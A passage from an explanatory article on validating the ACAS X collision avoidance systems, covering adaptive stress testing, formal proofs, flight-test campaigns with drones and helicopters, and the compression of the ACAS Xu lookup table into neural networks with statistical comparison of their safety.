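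The definition of failure is also less settled for small drones. Katz and colleagues cite proposals for a smaller NMAC volume when small drones meet. A risk ratio based on the smaller volume would not be comparable with one based on the standard NMAC, even for the same encounters.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for failures, whereas random sampling estimates how often they occur but finds few to study. Lee and colleagues, who were part of the team that validated ACAS Xa, applied adaptive stress testing to prototypes of that system during development but did not test ACAS Xu.

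The method pits a search program against the collision avoidance system. The program chooses the random events in the simulation, here the manoeuvres of pilots who are not following an advisory, to try to cause an NMAC. It receives a large reward if the run ends in one. Otherwise it loses points in proportion to the distance by which the aircraft missed each other, so closer misses score higher.

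The program also receives the logarithm of each manoeuvre's probability, so it favours likely failures over unlikely ones. Suppose one sequence of three manoeuvres has probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001. The logarithms add up to −6.9 for the first and −8.3 for the second, so the program favours the first. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.001 for the first sequence and 0.00025 for the second.

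The FAA supplied ACAS X as compiled software whose internal state the researchers could not inspect, so their search chose only the seeds for the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search could return to a promising point by replaying them. The researchers used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations from each point and focuses on those that have scored well.

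The search started from 100 two-aircraft encounters drawn from LLCEM and found an NMAC in 18. This is not an 18% failure rate, because the starting positions were already likely to lead to an NMAC and the search then steered towards one. Ordinary random sampling found no NMACs when Lee and colleagues gave it the same computing time on a laptop.

In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The advisory was to climb, but by the time the pilot obeyed, the ownship was below the intruder and climbed into it. Other failures required a sudden steep manoeuvre towards the other aircraft, or a pilot who moved hard against the advisory before obeying it. Designers could make the system alert earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then alert more often in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues judged these cases too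 rare to justify the extra alerts.

The most important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates each pair separately, and an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they pass above and below it. The search found encounters in which all three received conflicting messages. ACAS X then gave each the same vertical speed to follow, so they approached each other horizontally without separating vertically. The ACAS X developers already knew of the problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it when Lee and colleagues published.

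A second version of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters where only one fails. Lee and colleagues ran 2,700 searches and kept the ten best paths from each. Of these 27,000 paths, 28 contained an NMAC with ACAS Xa but not with TCAS. With the roles swapped, 39 contained an NMAC with TCAS but not with ACAS Xa.

ACAS X plainly induced one of the 28. Two aircraft were approaching each other vertically, each at more than 70 ft per second, or 4,200 ft a minute. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they were moving too fast to comply before they crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisories in their original directions, which now sent the aircraft back towards each other, and they had an NMAC. In the TCAS simulation, the aircraft received no advisory and passed safely.

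TCAS failed in different ways. In one encounter, it issued advisories just as two aircraft were crossing in altitude, then reversed them, and the failure occurred when the aircraft crossed a third time. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them. Lee and colleagues suggest that ACAS X's better tracking helped, since both systems must estimate an intruder's vertical speed from altitude reports in 25 ft steps.

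The researchers reported their results to the ACAS X developers, who could use them to assess the remaining risk and revise the logic. If the program finds no NMAC from a given start, that does not prove there is none, because the search may have missed it.

### Formal analysis of the vertical tables

A proof can cover every path in a model, including those that no search has tried. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) applied this method to the vertical advisories of ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They modeled the aircraft's continuous motion with equations and the advisories as discrete switches between flight modes. They then proved, with the help of a computer, the geometric conditions under which an advisory prevents an NMAC.

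As a simplified example of such a condition, suppose two aircraft in level flight are closing head-on at 600 ft per second, with the intruder 300 ft above the ownship. The ownship is advised to climb at 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft per second, and responds at once. It comes within 100 ft of the intruder's altitude after 8 seconds and is 100 ft above the intruder after 16. An NMAC occurs if the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally at any time in between. The climb is therefore unsafe if it begins when they are between 4,300 and 10,100 ft apart horizontally. If they are closer, they pass before the ownship has climbed to within 100 ft of the intruder's altitude. If they are farther apart, the ownship is already more than 100 ft above the intruder when they meet.

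Once such conditions exist for every advisory, a program can look up the table's advisory for a given state and check whether the state lies in that advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues did this with a development version of ACAS X and found states in which its advisory conflicted with the proven conditions.

If no advisory is safe in a state, the designers cannot resolve such a conflict by changing the table entry. If another advisory would have been safe, the entry deserves investigation. Even then, the encounter may end safely, because ACAS X updates its advisory every second and may strengthen or reverse it in time. The listed states are therefore candidates for review, and the designers can decide whether to change the costs, add an online cost or accept the behaviour.

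Lee and colleagues point out that exhaustive methods struggle with large systems, so researchers simplify the model or check only part of the system, as Jeannin and colleagues did. A state that passes the check is safe if the aircraft and pilots behave as the equations assume. Researchers later attempted similar proofs for the neural networks that approximate an ACAS Xu table.

### How far the numbers can be trusted

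Errors in the encounter model lead to errors in the risk ratio. LLCEM describes American traffic in 2007 and 2008, before drones were common, so engineers cannot use it to estimate how often a drone on a survey pattern will meet a crop duster. They can adjust the weights to correct for a change in how often each type of encounter occurs, but this does not help with types that the model never generates.

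Stroeve argues that validation studies have relied heavily on large sets of encounters while paying limited attention to sensor errors and differences in how pilots respond. Lee and colleagues, for example, assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always complied after exactly five or three seconds, and Londner assumed the same delays.

The assumed rate of pilot compliance can affect the simulated risk more than improvements to the logic do. Suppose a system has a risk ratio of 0.03 when every pilot obeys. If one pilot in ten ignores the advisory and has the same risk as without the system, the ratio becomes 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.127, more than four times as high. Improving the logic so that the full-compliance ratio falls by 20%, to 0.024, would lower the overall ratio only to about 0.122.

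A system with a low risk ratio can still cause some collisions. In the example with 100,000 encounters, the system prevented 1,960 NMACs and caused 20. An operator whose drones often fly in the kind of encounter that produced those 20 could have a much worse ratio than the average. That kind might make up 1,000 of the encounters, with 10 NMACs when the system is off. If the system prevented none of those 10 and caused 20 more, the ratio for that kind would be 30 ÷ 10 = 3, so drones in those encounters would be safer with the system switched off.

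## What have flight tests shown?

Flight tests involve real sensor errors, delays and pilot reactions, while a simulation includes only those that engineers have modeled. In flight, radars lose track of the intruder, radio links delay the data, autopilots take time to start a turn, and pilots hesitate. Flights also expose faults in how the equipment fits together. In 2025 the avionics company Sagetech installed a prototype of ACAS Xr, the rotorcraft version, on a ScanEagle drone. Connecting it to the drone's GPS receiver disrupted the data that the drone needed to fly, so the team added a second receiver, according to the company's *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA*.

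Besides the 2017 quadrotor tests described earlier, these are the main campaigns with drones and helicopters:

| Date | System | Aircraft carrying it | Intruders | Encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2014 | ACAS Xu, early version | Ikhana (large drone) | Predator B drone, crewed aircraft | 170 |
| Aug 2016 | ACAS Xu Version 2 | Firebird (optionally piloted) | Crewed aircraft | Not stated |
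| Until Nov 2016 | ACAS Xu, development version | Predator B | Crewed aircraft | Not stated |
| Summer 2017 | ACAS Xu, development version | Ikhana | Not stated | Not stated |
| Oct 2018 | ACAS sXu, development version | Small drones | Crewed and uncrewed aircraft | Not stated |
| 2021 | ACAS Xr, development version | Piper Archer, Penguin C drone | Piper Archer, Cessna 172 | Not stated |
| Oct 2023 | ACAS Xr version 3 | S-76B helicopter | S-70 helicopter | 33 planned |
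| Apr–Jul 2025 | ACAS Xr prototype | Two drones, and a Cessna standing in for a third | Light aircraft | 270 |
| 2025 | ACAS Xr version 4 | Cessna Caravan | Cessna 182, small drone | 56 |

### How engineers stage a near miss

The aircraft in a flight test have to come close enough to trigger an advisory without putting anyone at serious risk. One way is to script paths that narrowly miss, as NASA and Sikorsky did when they flew two helicopters against each other over Long Island Sound in 2023 (Rorie and Smith, *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*). If neither pilot reacted, the helicopters would still pass at least 0.1 nautical miles (about 600 ft) apart horizontally and 150 ft vertically. When they flew at the same altitude, the horizontal minimum was 0.2 nautical miles.

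The crews broke off an encounter if they could not see the other helicopter when it was 0.75 nautical miles away, or if the two were not moving apart when the distance was 0.25 nautical miles. Two helicopters meeting head-on at 90 knots each close that half-mile difference in ten seconds. Each helicopter also had a safety pilot who could take full control.

The other way is to keep the aircraft well apart in altitude and alter the data that the logic receives. If the intruder is 1,000 ft above the drone, subtracting 1,000 ft from its reported altitude makes the logic respond as if the two were level. Reliable Robotics, a company that automates Cessna Caravans, altered radar altitudes for its encounters with a small drone because regulations did not allow the aircraft to fly close enough. This method is safer, but it cannot test how well the radar measures altitude.

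### ACAS Xu on large drones

The first ACAS Xu flight-test campaign took place at Edwards Air Force Base in California in November and December 2014, according to *ACAS-Xu Initial Self-Separation Flight Tests* (Marston and Baca, 2015). Ikhana, NASA's civilian version of the Predator B, tracked other aircraft using their transponders, ADS-B and a radar built by General Atomics. *NASA, FAA, Industry Conduct Initial Sense-and-Avoid Test* (2015), a NASA statement published by Design World, reports nine flights, 170 encounters and over 50 hours of data.

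The team began with crewed intruders, one at a time, and then flew Ikhana against a Predator B in what NASA says was the first air-to-air collision avoidance test between two drones. *Transforming Our Perception of Drones* (Miller, 2015) explains how the drone responded. If the intruder had a transponder or ADS-B, the system could advise a climb or descent. If only the radar could detect the intruder, the system advised a turn. The remote pilot saw the advisory first. If the pilot sent no command within a few seconds, the drone began the manoeuvre itself, though the pilot could still override it.

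Ikhana's project manager told Miller that the team never had to abort because the system missed an intruder, and that the avoidance manoeuvres were smooth. NASA announced that the flights had validated its simulation models of radar and ADS-B. But neither account gives miss distances, tracking errors or the share of advisories that were correct, so readers cannot check these claims.

The second round tested ACAS Xu Version 2 on Northrop Grumman's Firebird, according to the press release *FAA, Industry and Academia Partner on Flight Tests of Sense-and-Avoid Avionics System* (AviationPros, 2017). The avionics company ACSS ran the software on a traffic computer that it already sold for TCAS. The Firebird flew at Mojave, California, in August 2016 with a safety pilot aboard. ACSS flew a King Air as an intruder and recorded its GPS position so that engineers could check the system's tracks against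 it. A parallel campaign with a Predator B ended that November.

ACSS's president told AIN that the results exceeded his expectations, although some errors had occurred in "corner cases" (unusual combinations of conditions). He did not say what they were. The flights showed that the existing computer was fast enough for the tests, but ACSS would have had to modify it for the complete system. The company expected that system to need up to 16 GB of data, about three times the size of the tables in the final standard.

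ACSS and its partners planned a third round at Edwards for summer 2017 to test upgrades to the logic. This was probably the campaign listed as ACAS Xu Flight Test 2 in *UAS-NAS NASA 870 Ikhana UAS No Chase COA (NCC) Flights* (Marston, Valkov and Flock, 2018).

Several other Ikhana flights tested different collision avoidance systems. Shephard Media's *NASA Ikhana flies with detect and avoid avionics* reports that the drone carried TCAS II when it flew through ordinary US airspace without a chase plane in June 2018. NASA's Flight Test 4 in 2016 also used TCAS. Flight Test 6, in 2019, used NASA's DAIDALUS algorithm. NASA (2020) found that the remote pilots' decisions and the intruders' manoeuvres were leading reasons why avoidance failed in those flights. That finding matters for any system that leaves the manoeuvre to a remote pilot, but it does not measure ACAS Xu's performance.

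### ACAS sXu at Griffiss Airport

ACAS sXu first flew in October 2018 at Griffiss Airport in New York State, according to *Key UAS Detect-and-Avoid System Tested Successfully in N.Y.* (Lillian, 2018). The sXu software ran on board a drone and issued advisories in flight, using tracks from a small Fortem Technologies radar. The partners also ran the logic on remote servers and reported that it avoided traffic about as well as the onboard version. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that in one test a drone flew beyond its pilot's sight, up to 1.34 nautical miles away.

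These flights showed that a small drone could carry a radar and run the logic at the same time. The announcement does not report the number of encounters, the miss distances or any false alerts, so readers cannot tell how reliably the drone avoided other aircraft.

### Measured results from ACAS Xr

The ACAS Xr flight tests have produced more detailed public results. The first flights, in 2021, used two Piper Archers and then a Penguin C drone. Sagetech's chief executive told Aviation Today (2021) that "in all cases, the logic appeared to do what it was supposed to".

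NASA's 2023 helicopter flights, which relied on ADS-B to detect the intruder, had more mixed results. ACAS Xr issued advisories in 22 encounters, and the pilots followed every one but considered the advisories in three encounters unacceptable. In one, ACAS Xr turned the helicopter 122 degrees, in the same direction as the intruder was flying. In the other two, the advisory changed from a climb to a level-off and back to a climb within seconds. In a fourth encounter, ACAS Xr advised a descent and then a level-off while the intruder was still descending towards the helicopter, and the test conductor stopped the run.

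The full compliance in the 2023 flights is weak evidence of compliance in everyday flying. In an earlier simulator study, pilots disregarded up to 40% of advisories, most often because they were close to terrain. The 2023 flights stayed above 1,500 ft, so terrain was never a concern.

Sagetech's 2025 flights in North Dakota, with 270 encounters, tested how ACAS Xr performs with radar when an intruder does not broadcast its position. None of the three radars met the requirements for continuous tracking:

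- **DeTect (ground radar):** It tracked the intruder about 75% of the time on average, against a required 95%. Its data took over three seconds to reach the drone. At a closing speed of 150 knots, the aircraft come about 760 ft closer in that time.
- **Vantis (ground radar network):** Its data usually arrived in under 1.5 seconds, but its radar reached 95% tracking in only six of 34 runs.
- **EchoFlight (onboard radar):** It often showed one intruder as several. Its altitude readings could vary by about 2,000 ft while the intruder flew level.

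Neither ground radar measured altitude. For DeTect, the team used altitudes from the intruder's ADS-B broadcasts, which an aircraft without ADS-B would not provide. Even so, Sagetech judged most of the advisories reasonable. The most common faults were turns that reversed direction just as the aircraft passed each other, and advisories that continued after the intruder had gone.

Reliable Robotics reported the weakest results, from flights at Hollister Municipal Airport in California. ACAS Xr gave appropriate guidance in 67.7% of the encounters the company assessed. In 25.8%, the aircraft needed to act but the guidance came too late. These percentages correspond to 21 and 8 of 31 encounters. With so few encounters, the underlying rate of appropriate guidance could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 81%. The company suspected poor tracking of intruders through Mode C, an older type of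 transponder reply. Range errors reached thousands of feet in most encounters, and in many the system had no usable track.

Weitering's (2026) press account of the same flights, *Reliable Completes Detect-and-avoid Tests Near Airports*, does not mention these problems. It reports the company's view that the tests confirmed how the logic behaves near airports, and identifies the system as ACAS Xu.

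### Why flights cannot confirm the risk figure

Even if all 170 encounters in the 2014 campaign ended without a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the flights could not rule out an NMAC risk of 1.7% per encounter, because a system with that risk would still get through 170 encounters without one about one time in twenty. That risk is about a hundred times the probability of 0.000174 that Lincoln Laboratory found for ACAS Xa in simulation. Ruling out a risk above 0.000174 with the same confidence would take about 17,000 encounters without an NMAC, or almost ten years of flying at 170 encounters every five weeks.

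Staged flights, however many, cannot measure the risk in real traffic because engineers choose the encounters. They fly many head-on and crossing paths because these trigger advisories, regardless of how common they are. Staged flights also can't provide a risk ratio, which compares the risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) with and without the system. NASA's two helicopters had no NMACs in 2023, but they would have had none if both had stayed on their planned paths.

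Flight tests are much more useful for checking a simulation's assumptions. Each encounter provides only one data point on whether an NMAC occurred, but it can provide a new measurement of tracking error every second. About 200 independent measurements are enough to estimate the standard deviation of that error to within roughly 5%. Successive errors tend to be similar, so collecting enough data takes more than 200 seconds of flying, but it is still practical. Engineers can then put the measured errors into the simulator, rerun the encounters they flew, and check whether the advisories match.

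ACSS said a main purpose of the Firebird flights was to validate simulation models. General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (2022) carried out a separate project for the FAA to validate models of detect-and-avoid sensors.

Such measurements can show that a simulated risk figure does not apply to a particular aircraft. Safety studies of ACAS X usually assume that pilots respond to a first advisory in five seconds. In NASA's helicopter flights, pilots using the version of ACAS Xr for crewed helicopters took two seconds on average at cruising speed but almost seven at low speed, where they also had to accelerate without a spoken alert to do so. With the version for uncrewed helicopters, they took six or seven seconds even at cruising speed. Likewise, a simulation that assumes 95% radar tracking would overstate the safety of a drone that relies on the DeTect radar.

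The measurements can also be unrepresentative. The two-second average comes from only two responses, both by test pilots who knew an advisory was coming.

### Which software has flown

All the campaigns in the table tested development versions. The ACAS Xu flights ended more than three years before RTCA published DO-386, and the Griffiss flights took place four years before RTCA approved DO-396. The ACAS Xr standard was still a draft during the 2025 flights. Engineers kept changing the logic after each campaign, which may have fixed faults seen in flight or introduced new ones. For example, Sagetech reports that version 5 of ACAS Xr stops advisories from switching between intruders, and it recommends new flights to check the corrections.

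None of the accounts of these flights mentions a neural network. ACSS described the ACAS Xu logic it flew in 2016 as a seven-dimensional lookup table. ACAS sXu had also flown only with tables when Irfan and colleagues wrote.

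## How was the ACAS Xu table compressed into neural networks?

In 2016, Julian, Lopez and colleagues at Stanford University, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT Lincoln Laboratory proposed replacing the horizontal table of ACAS Xu with a neural network that takes up a thousandth of the space. Their paper, *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, compared the network with a method that folds the table. In 2018, Julian and colleagues replaced the single network with 45 smaller ones that run faster. Both studies used the early prototype table, not the tables in the published standard.

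### A table twenty times too large

The prototype table scores the same five advisories as the sXu prototype: clear of conflict (COC) and a weak or strong turn to either side. It uses the seven variables of the horizontal logic, which research papers write with these symbols:

| Symbol | Variable |
|---|---|
| ρ | Distance from the ownship to the intruder |
| θ | Bearing of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading |
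| ψ | Intruder's heading relative to the ownship's heading |
| v_own | Ownship speed |
| v_int | Intruder speed |
| τ | Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation |
| a_prev | Previous advisory |

The symbol τ has a different meaning here from the tau in TCAS, which estimates the time to closest approach.

The grid has 2,662,704 combinations of the first five variables, according to *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018), which took the grid values from experts on the system. With nine values of τ and five previous advisories, this comes to about 120 million states and 600 million scores. At four bytes each, the scores take up 2.4 GB.

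Dynamic programming produced a table of several hundred gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180 by removing grid points in regions where the scores change smoothly, since the remaining points represent those regions well.

Modern computers can easily hold the 2.4 GB table, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the team wanted the logic to run on avionics already in service. Those systems have no formal storage limit, but in 2018 Julian and colleagues estimated that they could hold anything under 120 MB, a twentieth of the table's size.

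Simpler methods saved too little memory or were too inaccurate. Tests on the airliner tables had shown that two bytes per score worked as well as four, but this would only reduce the horizontal table to 1.2 GB. Image-style file compression saves disk space, but the computer must unpack the data into memory before using it, and with several intruders nearby, the system may need any part of the table at any moment. Fitting a straight-line formula to the scores gave a typical error of 17.9, about the same as their standard deviation, so it did little better than predicting the average score everywhere.

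### Folding the table and growing trees

The 2016 team's folding method, called *origami compression*, stores similar parts of the table only once. It works in three steps:

1. Split the table into 25 smaller ones, one for each pair of previous advisory and candidate advisory.
2. For each horizontal geometry in each small table, find the lowest value across all values of τ. Store these minimums in a separate offset table and subtract them from the small table.
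3. Compare what remains of the 25 tables, and keep a single copy of any that differ by less than a chosen tolerance.

Turning left in one encounter is equivalent to turning right in its mirror image, so the two can also share a table. The computer recovers a score by adding an entry from the shared table to one from the offset table, which takes about 30% longer than a direct lookup.

*Policy error* is the share of table states in which the compressed version prefers a different advisory from the table. It rises as the tolerance increases:

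| Tolerance | Shared tables | Size | Policy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 15 | 812.6 MB | 0.34% |
| 0.002 | 8 | 492.6 MB | 0.36% |
| 0.003 | 7 | 446.9 MB | 5.98% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 172.7 MB | 11.61% |

Even the last row, with everything merged into one table, is above 120 MB. The reported sizes are consistent with two bytes per number. At that precision the 25 offset tables alone take about 130 MB, so no amount of merging in the third step could have met the target.

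A *decision tree* compares one variable at a time with a threshold, for example by checking whether the intruder is closer than 8,000 ft, and follows a branch according to the result. Each path through the tree ends in a leaf that stores the average scores of the table states that reach it. The tree saves space where many neighbouring states have similar scores. In the 2018 tests, trees of up to 100 MB met the storage target, but their policy error was over 6%.

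### Training a network to keep the advisories

The 2016 network takes the seven variables as inputs and produces five scores, one per advisory. It has six hidden layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network built from them is a *ReLU network*. This one has about 600,000 weights and constants, which take up 2.4 MB at four bytes each.

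The team trained the network on the whole table, in batches of 65,536 states. Training took 1,200 passes through the data and ran for four days on four graphics processors. Most machine learning projects hold back some examples to test the network on unseen data, but this network was meant to reproduce a finite table, so the team could check it against every entry. That check does not cover states between grid points, where the table has no entries.

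#### Why ordinary training changes advisories

Training usually minimises the squared error between the network's scores and the correct ones. This gives accurate scores but can still rank the advisories in the wrong order, because the best two often have nearly equal scores.

Suppose that the table gives a strong left turn a score of 5.0 and COC a score of 4.9, and that the highest score wins. Two networks approximate these scores:

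| | Strong left | COC | Advisory | Squared error | Asymmetric loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 5.0 | 4.9 | Strong left | | |
| Network A | 4.9 | 5.0 | COC | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Network B | 5.15 | 4.75 | Strong left | 0.045 | 0.045 |

Network A has the smaller squared error but gives the wrong advisory. Ordinary training would prefer it to network B.

The team therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which multiplies the squared error when the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high, because these errors push the scores towards the wrong order. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times the multiplier for the others, because each state has one best advisory and four others. The last column of the table uses multipliers of 8 and 2 for illustration. Both of network A's errors push the scores towards the wrong order, so its loss is 8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01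 = 0.10. Network B's errors only widen the gap between the two advisories, so its loss stays at 0.045 and training favours network B.

The team trained the network to score each advisory instead of only naming the best one, because ACAS Xu needs the scores to average over the intruder's possible positions and to combine the threats from several intruders.

The network kept 90–94% of the table's turn advisories when trained with the asymmetric loss, compared with only 72–74% with ordinary squared error. The overall policy error was about 2%, lower than that of all but the largest decision trees.

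The 2% figure is an average, mostly over states in which the table prefers COC. Where the table calls for a turn, the network changed 6–10% of the advisories. It was also much less accurate about the second-best advisory. In 2016, Julian and colleagues found that the network's best two advisories, or their order, differed from the table's in 24% of states, compared with 7% for the most accurate origami version. The second-best advisory matters when something rules out the best one, such as a "do not turn left" message from another aircraft.

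### From one network to 45

The network saved memory but needed far more computation than the table, because every evaluation uses all 600,000 weights. In the 2018 comparison, it took 50 times as long to compute an advisory.

One evaluation took 0.6 milliseconds on a modern computer, but the system may need hundreds every second because it has to handle up to 30 intruders, evaluate several possible states for each, and look ahead to determine how long an advisory should last. Five hundred evaluations would take 0.3 seconds on that computer, so an avionics processor four times slower would miss the one-second deadline.

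The team first tried *pruning*, which removes the connections with the smallest weights. They removed 2% at a time and retrained the network after each cut. Both the score error and the policy error had doubled by the time 60% of the connections were gone, whereas image-recognition networks can lose 90% without getting worse. Storing a pruned network also adds some overhead, so pruning could not have reduced storage by a factor of 50.

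The solution was to divide the table into 45 parts, one for each combination of the five previous advisories and nine values of τ, and train a separate small network on each part. Each network in this *45-network array* needs only the five remaining variables as inputs, and the system evaluates only the network for the current combination. Each has about a fiftieth as many weights as the original network, so computing an advisory takes 3% less time than looking it up in the table. Training also became faster, taking about two hours per network and a day for the whole set.

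Dividing the single network into small ones removed two advantages. Training at one value of τ could improve the single network's scores at another, and that network could also give intermediate scores for values of τ between grid points.

#### The published networks are slightly different

The array in the 2018 paper has six hidden layers of 45 units. The public networks that researchers use as a test problem have 300 hidden units in six layers, or 50 per layer, as Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, describe. The arithmetic for the two sizes is:

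| Units per layer | Weights and constants per network | Total for 45 networks | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10,850 | 488,250 | 1.95 MB |
| 50 | 13,305 | 598,725 | 2.39 MB |

Both are about the same size as the single network. The public networks also use the opposite sign, so the best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

The simulation results in the 2018 paper therefore may not apply to the public networks. Katz, Barrett and colleagues also found an input for which one public network contradicted the table. They expected the developers to retrain that network, which suggests that the public set was not final.

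### Two repairs to the training

In 10 million simulated encounters, the first version of the array had 25% more near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and 76% more reversals than the table. The team traced much of this to how they had prepared the training data.

#### Removing a cliff from the scores

The table penalizes ending an alert too early. If an alert is active and the aircraft would pass within 4,000 ft of each other on straight paths, the table lowers the score for COC. The score changes abruptly at this threshold. For two aircraft that are far apart and flying in opposite directions along parallel lines, the score for COC is about zero if the lines are 4,100 ft apart, but −15 or lower if they are 3,900 ft apart.

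A ReLU network is a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump with a steep slope. Fitting that slope takes many of the network's weights, which leaves fewer for the rest of the table. The errors were largest along the edge but also appeared in states far from it.

Unlike other penalties in the table, this one does not spread to neighbouring states during dynamic programming, because once the system chooses COC, the previous advisory becomes COC and the penalty no longer applies. The team could therefore subtract it from the training data and add it back to the network's output in flight. The onboard software needs only the two aircraft's positions and velocities to calculate how close they would pass and whether the penalty applies.

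With this change, the networks matched the scores more accurately even at short distances, where the penalty had not been the main difficulty. But part of the decision now lies outside the network, so checking the network alone does not cover the complete logic.

#### Training with online costs

The second problem came from the asymmetric loss. ACAS Xu adds online costs in flight, one of which lowers the scores of COC and weak turns after a strong turn, so that the system does not end or weaken the turn too soon. This adjustment worked with the table but had much less effect on the networks.

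Suppose that, after a strong left turn, the table gives COC a score of 5.0 and another strong left turn a score of 4.8. An online cost of 0.5 lowers the COC score to 4.5, so the system continues the turn. A network trained with the asymmetric loss might give scores of 5.3 and 4.6, because the loss favours errors that widen the gap. The same online cost then lowers the COC score to 4.8, which is still the higher score, so the system ends the turn.

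The team fixed this by adding the online costs to the table's scores before picking the best advisory, then using that advisory to decide which errors the loss would multiply. The network still learned the original scores, but its small errors were now less likely to change the advisory that the system would choose in flight.

This makes the networks depend on particular online costs, so a large change to those costs could require designers to train the networks again.

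### Are the networks as safe as the table?

In the 2016 simulations, the single network appeared safer than the table. Over about 1.5 million encounters, the probability of an NMAC was 0.0001546 with the table and 0.0001272 with the network, a reduction of 18%. The network also alerted slightly less often, in 53.1% of encounters compared with 55.5% for the table, and reversed fewer advisories.

For the 2018 tests, the team first modified the table to reduce split advisories. They then compared the new table with three versions of the array over 10 million encounters:

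| Version | NMAC | Alert | Reversal | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updated table | 0.0001472 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| First array | 0.0001846 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| Array with the penalty removed from training | 0.0001564 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
| Final array, also trained with online costs | 0.0001451 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

In 2018, Julian and colleagues concluded that the final array of networks outperformed the table on every measure except reversals, which they said increased slightly. The published results have no confidence intervals, but the chance variation can be estimated by treating the encounters as independent and equally weighted. The probabilities can then be converted to counts. The standard deviation of a count of rare events is roughly its square root, so the differences can be expressed in standard deviations.

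| Comparison with the table | NMACs, table | NMACs, network | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (2016) | 232 | 191 | 2.0 fewer |
| First array | 1,472 | 1,846 | 6.5 more |
| Array with the penalty removed | 1,472 | 1,564 | 1.7 more |
| Final array | 1,472 | 1,451 | 0.4 fewer |

On this estimate, the first array was clearly worse than the table, and the two repairs together clearly helped. The final array had 21 fewer NMACs than the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are consistent with an NMAC risk anywhere from about 9% below the table's to 6% above it, so they show that the two are similar but not that the network is safer. The 2016 advantage is two standard deviations, which is borderline.

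The final array's other measures differed from the table's by far too much to be chance. The array had 16% more reversals, a difference of almost 60 standard deviations, and 17% fewer split advisories.

The estimate is approximate for two reasons. The 2016 encounters were weighted unequally, and a few heavily weighted encounters can make a result much less certain than the raw counts suggest. The table and the networks were also tested on the same encounters, which makes the comparison more precise. The published figures do not show which effect is larger. Even so, unequal weights would have to reduce the effective number of encounters more than tenfold before chance could plausibly explain the first array's extra NMACs.

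### Can a copy be better than the original?

Both papers attribute the network's good results to its smoothness. With nearest-neighbour lookup, the table's scores jump at the midpoint between grid points. The network's scores change gradually and may be closer to those in a much finer table.

Individual encounters fit this explanation. In one encounter from the 2018 paper, the network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided an NMAC that occurred with the table. In another, the network turned the ownship in a different direction than the table did and again avoided an NMAC. But these are selected examples, and a fair test would also count the encounters in which only the network failed.

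The origami results show that a compressed table can have fewer NMACs than the original without being smooth. With a tolerance of 0.003, the folded table had an NMAC probability of 0.0001296, almost as low as the network's, because it alerted more often, in 65% of encounters. More frequent alerting cannot explain the network's result, since the network alerted less often than the original table. Still, the folded table's result means that a lower NMAC rate alone is not evidence of better interpolation.

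The first array is stronger evidence against relying on smoothness. Its networks are also continuous in the five variables that describe the horizontal geometry, but it had 25% more NMACs than the table, so any benefit from smoothness was smaller than the harm from fitting errors.

A direct test would compare the network with the same table read by interpolation, as in the airliner logic, but neither paper reports one. If the interpolated table did as well as the network, smoothness would likely explain the network's performance, and designers could get the same benefit without one. Interpolation would be slower, because each lookup across six continuous variables combines up to 64 grid points instead of reading one.

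A network could also outperform its table because some of its departures from the table help by luck. The table's advisories are optimal for the simple model used to compute them, while the simulated encounters come from a different, more realistic one. The smoothness explanation remains plausible, but the 2018 results give little reason to expect a network to be safer than its table.

### What became of the proposal

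In October 2018, Păsăreanu and colleagues wrote that the FAA was exploring a version of ACAS Xu that used the 45 networks. The standard that RTCA and EUROCAE published two years later uses lookup tables, and no public account describes a flight with the networks.

The 2016 paper already mentioned "significant certification concerns", and the 2018 paper called the use of neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics unprecedented. The 2018 paper suggested that mathematical proofs about the networks might eventually be used to certify them. Researchers used the networks to work on such proofs, and the networks became a standard test problem for verification software.

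ACAS Xu also became a test case for certification methods. EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing a standard for machine learning in aviation, and *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies the ideas behind it to ACAS Xu.

A network trained on the prototype would not adequately replace the standardised tables. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) compared five of the public networks with their ACAS Xu tables. The networks matched 92–99% of the clear-of-conflict (COC) entries but only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Boniol and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of approximating the narrow, complex regions where the aircraft has to turn.

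The tables in the comparison have almost 90 million states for each previous advisory, compared with about 24 million in the prototype, so the networks were not trained on them. Some of the disagreement therefore probably comes from changes to the logic rather than compression errors, and the low figures are not a fair measure of how well the method would work on the newer tables.

### Does the storage argument still hold?

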